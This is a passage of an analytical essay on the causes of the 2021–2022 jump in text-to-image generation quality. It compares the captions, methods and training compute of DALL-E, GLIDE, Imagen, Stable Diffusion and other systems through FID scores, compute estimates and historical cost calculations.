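PixArt-α (2023), from the table above, started from a network that could already generate images of ImageNet's categories and was then trained to follow captions. Degeorge and colleagues describe the resulting savings as dramatic. Its roughly 25 million training images included 20 million high-quality ones with synthetic captions, part of them proprietary. It beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all three measures in the table. But it also had a transformer in place of the U-Net, ImageNet pretraining, better captions and more carefully chosen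 images, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered most.

In 2024 three of the researchers behind the ImageNet experiment and another colleague reported matching Stable Diffusion with a hundredth of the processor time. During training, they give the network a measure of how well each caption fits its image, so that it can learn less from bad captions. This let them keep the web text, which the other projects replaced.

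All of these groups knew which designs worked, and they could download autoencoders, text encoders and captioners that had cost others a great deal to develop. A low price in 2024 or 2025 is therefore a poor estimate of what the same result would have cost in 2021.

### The indirect use of web captions

The small-data experiments count the images on which the generator trained. They leave out the pairs from which the borrowed networks had learned.

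| Experiment | Images for the generator | Writer of the captions | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCanvas | 26 to 67 million | BLIP-2, trained on LAION-400M | OpenCLIP, trained on LAION |
| Degeorge and colleagues | 1.2 million | LLaVA, with an image encoder from CLIP | Flan-T5, trained on text |
| Opt-In Art | under 10 million | LLaVA | BERT, trained on text |

LLaVA, which captioned ImageNet's photographs for Degeorge and colleagues, had to recognise the grass and the ball before it could mention them. Its image encoder came from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million web pairs, so the captions depended on a collection more than 300 times as large as ImageNet. The rise in GenEval score from 0.11 to 0.55 measures the value of those captions, and therefore part of the value of the web pairs.

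The dependence is limited because, as Gokaslan and colleagues point out, only text passes from the captioner to the generator. CommonCanvas never trained on LAION's pictures, so it had to learn what a pumpkin or an oil painting looks like from Flickr photos. BLIP-2 supplied the captions that identified a particular photo as showing a pumpkin. Human annotators could have written those too, at much greater expense. MS-COCO's captions took over 20,000 hours for about 120,000 images. At that rate, captioning ImageNet's 1.2 million photos would take about 200,000 hours, or roughly 100 people working for a year, and CommonCanvas's 67 million would take more than 11 million hours. MS-COCO has five captions per image, so a project that wanted only one would need less time. A rich company could therefore have had ImageNet captioned by hand before 2021, but hardly the Flickr collection.

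Web pairs can also influence a generator through its text encoder. CLIP's encoder arranges words partly by what the things they name look like, so a generator that uses it may start with some visual knowledge. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to prevent this. Its researchers wanted a model that knew as little about art as possible, so that they could teach it a style from a few examples. They trained it on photographs with LLaVA captions from the PixArt-α project, after removing most of the pictures that contained artworks. In a sample of 10,000 images, this filtering reduced the number containing art from 315 to 72. They estimated that more than 191 million images, about a third of the aesthetic subset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, contained artwork.

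*Opt-In Art* uses BERT as its text encoder because BERT learned from text alone. BERT may associate Van Gogh with swirling brush strokes, since books mention them, but it has never processed his paintings. Degeorge and colleagues used Flan-T5, which also learned from text, so their results don't depend on a text encoder trained on images. Both groups still relied on LLaVA for the captions, and the *Opt-In Art* researchers also used CLIP to find artworks to remove.

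To remove the remaining influence of web pairs, a group could train a captioner only on descriptions by paid annotators, such as those in MS-COCO, use it to caption ImageNet, and train the same generator on the result. If GenEval stayed near 0.55, the web pairs would have been convenient but not necessary. This captioner would probably do much worse on unusual objects, as early captioning programs did. In Sharma and Soricut's 2018 test, captioners trained on web text also did better.

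## Were captions, methods or budgets responsible for the jump?

Later experiments show what better captions or a larger network can add. Explaining the jump in 2021 and 2022 also requires knowing when researchers had the captions, methods and money, and which of these changed just before the pictures improved.

### Three explanations

The case for captions is that image-caption pairs had piled up on the web for over a decade before anyone trained a large generator on them. Common Crawl had archived alt text since 2008, and by 2018 Google could search 5 billion candidate images. With so many examples, any large enough network might have learned to produce images. The MetaCLIP researchers came close to this view in calling data the main reason for CLIP's success, though they were writing about recognition. If captions were responsible, the first serious attempt should have brought a sudden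 improvement, quite different methods should have worked about equally well, and anyone able to collect the pairs should have been able to follow cheaply.

People in the field often credit methods. Aditya Ramesh, the first author of the DALL-E paper, told VentureBeat (2023) about the day his colleague Alex Nichol first tried classifier-free guidance: "none of us were expecting such a drastic improvement in the results". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, called diffusion a breakthrough that most people in the area had not expected. If methods were responsible, results should have improved soon after particular discoveries, without more data or compute. A picture of a given quality should also have become cheaper to produce, and any group that could read the papers and afford a moderate training run should have been able to get similar results.

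Bigger budgets could explain the jump. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. Ramesh and colleagues concluded from DALL-E that scale might be a useful driver of progress, though by scale they meant larger datasets as well as larger networks. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, told VentureBeat that his company had begun "aggressively funding and supporting this space" in the summer of 2021. If spending was responsible, the most expensive training runs should have produced the best pictures, and smaller groups should have had to wait for prices to fall.

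### The main systems compared

None of the developers in the table published their training compute in FLOP, so all the compute figures are estimates, in units of 10²² FLOP. Those in the first compute column are based on the size and length of each training run, except for GLIDE and Imagen, whose figures are based on comparisons with other systems. The second column contains Epoch AI's estimates. A dash means there is no usable figure.

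| System | Date | Method | Image-caption pairs | Compute, from the run | Compute, Epoch AI | Zero-shot FID, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-GAN | Aug 2020 | GAN | 80,000 images | – | – | 19.32 (not zero-shot) |
| DALL-E | Jan 2021 | autoregressive | 250 million | 4 | 4.7 | 27.5 |
| CogView | May 2021 | autoregressive | 30 million | 2.3 | 2.7 | 27.1 |
| LAFITE | Nov 2021 | GAN with CLIP | 3.3 million | – | – | 26.9 |
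| GLIDE | Dec 2021 | diffusion | 250 million | about 4 | – | 12.24 |
| Make-A-Scene | Mar 2022 | autoregressive | – | – | 0.64 | 11.84 |
| DALL-E 2 | Apr 2022 | diffusion | 250 million, plus CLIP's | – | 34 | 10.39 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | diffusion | 860 million | up to 11 | 1.5 | 7.27 |
| Parti | June 2022 | autoregressive | about 800 million, plus labelled images | 45 | 51 | 7.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | Aug 2022 | latent diffusion | 2.3 billion | 5.1 | 5.0 | 8.6 to 9.6 (version 1.5) |

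Estimates of this kind can be far off. Epoch AI labels its records by confidence, and considers the best accurate to within a factor of 3 and the most speculative to within a factor of 30. It also revises its figures. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) put AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, above 10²³ FLOP, but Epoch AI's later list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, less than a hundredth of that.

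For DALL-E, CogView, Parti and Stable Diffusion, the two columns agree to within about a fifth, but both rely on much the same published details. Epoch AI's figure for DALL-E 2, 34 × 10²² FLOP, looks too high. The part of DALL-E 2 that draws the small image has the same design as GLIDE's main model and processed less than a third as many examples, so it should have needed about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The other parts and the new CLIP model add to this, but probably not enough to reach Epoch AI's figure. If that figure is right, OpenAI used about eight times as much compute as for GLIDE and only tied with it on realism. Otherwise, compute may not have increased much. DALL-E 2 is therefore weak evidence that budgets mattered.

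In the table, compute predicts FID poorly. Meta's Make-A-Scene used about a seventh of DALL-E's compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, and its FID was less than half of DALL-E's. Parti used at least four times as much compute as Imagen and scored the same. The number of pairs doesn't predict FID well either, since OpenAI trained the image-generating components of DALL-E, GLIDE and DALL-E 2 on the same 250 million pairs, though their scores differed. A model's date predicts its score better than either, as one would expect if new methods spread through publications. But FID doesn't measure some of what money bought, such as Parti's ability to write on signs.

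### From DALL-E to Stable Diffusion

DALL-E and Stable Diffusion are the most useful pair to compare because they used similar amounts of training compute. CompVis reported 150,000 A100-hours for Stable Diffusion, which comes to 5.1 × 10²² FLOP if the GPUs ran at 30 per cent of top speed. DALL-E used about 4 × 10²², so the increase was roughly a quarter, or only 6 per cent by Epoch AI's figures. Over the same step, the FID fell from 27.5 to about 9 and image width doubled.

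The amount of training material did rise. Counting repeats, DALL-E's transformer trained on 440 million examples and Stable Diffusion on 2.4 billion. Most of Stable Diffusion's images were 512 pixels wide, compared with 256 for DALL-E's, so it processed about 18 times as many pixels, but it used only about a fifteenth as many operations per pixel.

The difference in compute evidently came mainly from a method that let a much smaller network produce better images. Stable Diffusion's U-Net has 860 million parameters, while DALL-E's transformer has 12 billion, about 14 times as many. That ratio is close to the factor of 15 partly by luck, since a U-Net's compute isn't strictly proportional to its parameter count. Compression doesn't explain the difference, because both systems shrink each side of the image by a factor of 8 before the main network processes it.

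The pool of captioned images also grew, from 250 million to 2.3 billion. GLIDE helps to estimate how much this mattered, because OpenAI changed the method but kept DALL-E's data and approximate compute. GLIDE's FID was about 15 points lower than DALL-E's, while Stable Diffusion's was about 18 points lower. By this crude measure, roughly four-fifths of the improvement was possible without any new captions. This could understate the effect of the captions, because the last few points of FID may be harder to gain than the first, and MS-COCO doesn't test the names and styles that Stable Diffusion learned from the extra captions. The data might also have accounted for a larger share of the improvement if someone had trained DALL-E on LAION's pairs before switching to diffusion.

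In an online discussion, Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave two different reasons why smaller companies could match DALL-E 2 so soon: Stable Diffusion needed only modest compute, and processors had improved. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second and a V100 125 trillion, yet Google rented them out at similar prices. Cottier put the total gain at up to sixfold, because the A100 also comes with 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. But Stable Diffusion's developers used the 40-gigabyte version, and their small model didn't need much memory, so a factor of 2.5 is a safer estimate here. Cottier added that he had not looked into improvements in algorithms.

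The lower price affected who could build similar systems. DALL-E took an estimated 31 processor-years to train, or about 270,000 V100-hours. At $4 an hour, the rate behind the usual figure for Stable Diffusion, this comes to $1.1 million, compared with $600,000 for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion therefore probably cost less to train, even though the start-up behind it was advertising its willingness to spend. Neither figure includes failed experiments, which may have cost more than the final run.

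### One jump or two

The improvement from the GANs of 2020 to DALL-E was different in kind from later improvements. DALL-E had a far larger dataset and network than DF-GAN, and the amount of compute it used was also new for image generation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 600 times as much compute as Ho and colleagues did for their diffusion model of bedrooms. DALL-E improved on DF-GAN mainly in the range of things it could draw, not in FID.

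GLIDE's improvement, by contrast, did not require more image-caption pairs or much more compute. This suggests that more captions and money made a first jump possible in January 2021, and that better methods caused most of a second jump that began that December.

The reasons to count only one jump concern when companies showed their work to the public, not what the systems could do in the laboratory. Most people never used the original DALL-E, because OpenAI didn't release it. They went straight from the blurry pictures of earlier years to DALL-E 2, whose quality many found jaw-dropping, according to VentureBeat.

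The scores fit a sudden jump better than a steady improvement from DALL-E through VQGAN-CLIP, CogView and LAFITE to GLIDE. DALL-E, CogView and LAFITE all scored close to 27, and GLIDE scored 12 only a month after LAFITE.

CLIP is a better reason to connect the two jumps, since DALL-E and Stable Diffusion both relied on it. Without CLIP, the open systems of 2022 would have looked different or come later. But the second jump didn't require CLIP, since the best version of GLIDE used classifier-free guidance alone.

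The second jump required the data from the first. Better methods on a small dataset would probably have produced realistic pictures of only a limited range of subjects, judging by later models trained only on ImageNet.

Captions alone would not have produced the first jump. Even with web pairs, StyleGAN2 got worse when the GigaGAN researchers simply enlarged it. OpenAI also needed a network that kept improving with size, such as a transformer.

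### How early DALL-E could have been trained

Falling prices give one estimate of how early OpenAI, or someone else, could have trained DALL-E. Epoch AI collected the prices and speeds of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. The number of operations per second that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years for all processors and every 2.07 years for the 26 models common in machine learning. If d is the doubling time, the same training run n years earlier would have cost

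earlier cost = cost × 2^(n/d)

Starting from $1.1 million at the beginning of 2021, this gives the following costs:

| Start of | Doubling every 2.46 years | Doubling every 2.07 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.9 million | $2.1 million |
| 2017 | $3.4 million | $4.2 million |
| 2015 | $6.0 million | $8.2 million |
| 2013 | $10 million | $16 million |

Epoch AI has more confidence in a doubling time of about 2.5 years, because researchers partly just switched to better processors. Estimates for earlier years are less certain. For machine learning processors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which puts the cost in 2013 between about $6 million and $40 million. The trend also uses 32-bit speeds, whereas DALL-E trained mostly with 16-bit numbers. The doubling time for 16-bit speeds was similar, at 2.3 years, but that estimate is based on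 only 91 processors.

A large company could have paid any of these sums, but it is less clear whether it could have bought and connected enough processors. Epoch AI lists a 2016 Google project that used 800 graphics processors, close to DALL-E's 1,024. But that project tested many small networks side by side, which is much easier than dividing one large network among hundreds of processors.

The compute used in actual projects is a stricter test of what companies were willing and able to do. In Epoch AI's list, Google's 2016 translation system used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a seventh of DALL-E's total, and Facebook's 2018 hashtag network used less than a fifth of that total. The first project to exceed DALL-E was AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind that played the video game StarCraft II, with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in October 2019. That December, OpenAI's game-playing program also exceeded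 it, using 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. By this test, someone could have trained DALL-E about a year before OpenAI announced it.

The methods suggest a similar date. The transformer and van den Oord's image tokens were available by 2017, and Google published its caption filters in 2018. But Ramesh and colleagues also relied on three techniques that other researchers published in 2019: a transformer that skips part of the attention, a way of dividing parameters among processors, and a way of compressing the gradients that machines send each other. OpenAI might have managed without one of these at greater expense, but it can't have been more than a year or two late with this design. The captions had been available for longer than the rest, so they can't explain why the jump came in 2021 rather than 2018.

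With better methods, much earlier training runs would have been large enough. By Epoch AI's estimate, Make-A-Scene used 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly less than Google's translation system of 2016, and its FID was less than half of DALL-E's. The smallest version of Parti had an FID of 14.10 with about as much compute as the hashtag network of 2018, though it used a far larger collection of images and another model chose the best results. Even if the estimate for Make-A-Scene is three times too low, companies had reached the necessary amount of compute by September 2019, well before anyone knew how to produce such pictures with it.

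### How CLIP enlarged the usable stock

The effects of captions and methods are difficult to separate because the amount of usable data depends on the method for selecting it. LAION's volunteers used CLIP to filter their candidate pairs and kept about one in nine.

If the rejected pairs were useless, Stable Diffusion would have needed roughly nine times as many training examples without this selection to learn from the same number of good pairs, at a cost of about $5.4 million instead of $600,000. In DataComp's collection, 30 per cent of the pairs passed nearly the same threshold, so the multiple there would be a little over three. Both multiples are too high, because some rejected pairs have good captions, and a diffusion model can learn what things look like even from a badly captioned picture. But a saving of even a million dollars would have mattered to a start-up.

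CLIP filtering mattered less to the large laboratories, which had other ways of selecting pairs. The filtering therefore helps to explain why outsiders could build similar models in 2022, but not how OpenAI made DALL-E or GLIDE. The timing fits, since Rombach and colleagues trained a text-to-image model on LAION's data within a year of CLIP's release.

### Hardware and networks from other projects

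The image generators also benefited from spending on other kinds of AI. OpenAI published GPT-3 seven months before it announced DALL-E, and had trained it on V100s with more than six times DALL-E's compute. The rental prices in the calculations above may therefore overstate what training DALL-E cost OpenAI, which already had access to such machines and engineers who knew how to use them.

The same applies to processor development. Of the 81 models above 10²³ FLOP that Rahman and colleagues identified by April 2024, 69 were language models. Image generation accounted for little of the demand for large training runs, but its developers could use the processors that NVIDIA sold for all such runs. Rahman and colleagues estimated that 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. DALL-E and Stable Diffusion each needed about half that much compute.

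Finished networks are another way to reuse earlier spending. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google had used 3.3 × 10²² FLOP to train the full T5 model, whose encoder it later used in Imagen. OpenAI had used about 1.0 × 10²² for the largest CLIP model. Adding these to the generators changes the comparison:

| System | Generator (10²² FLOP) | Borrowed network (10²² FLOP) | Total (10²² FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
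| DALL-E | 4.7 | 1.0 (CLIP) | 5.7 |
| Imagen | 1.5 | 3.3 (T5) | 4.8 |
| Stable Diffusion | 5.0 | 1.0 (CLIP) | 6.0 |

Imagen and Stable Diffusion scored far better than DALL-E, although the totals are close. If Imagen's generator needed as much as the comparison with GLIDE allows, Imagen's total would be about 14 instead of 4.8, still less than a third of what Google spent on Parti, which had almost the same FID. Google had already spent some of the money behind Imagen by 2019.
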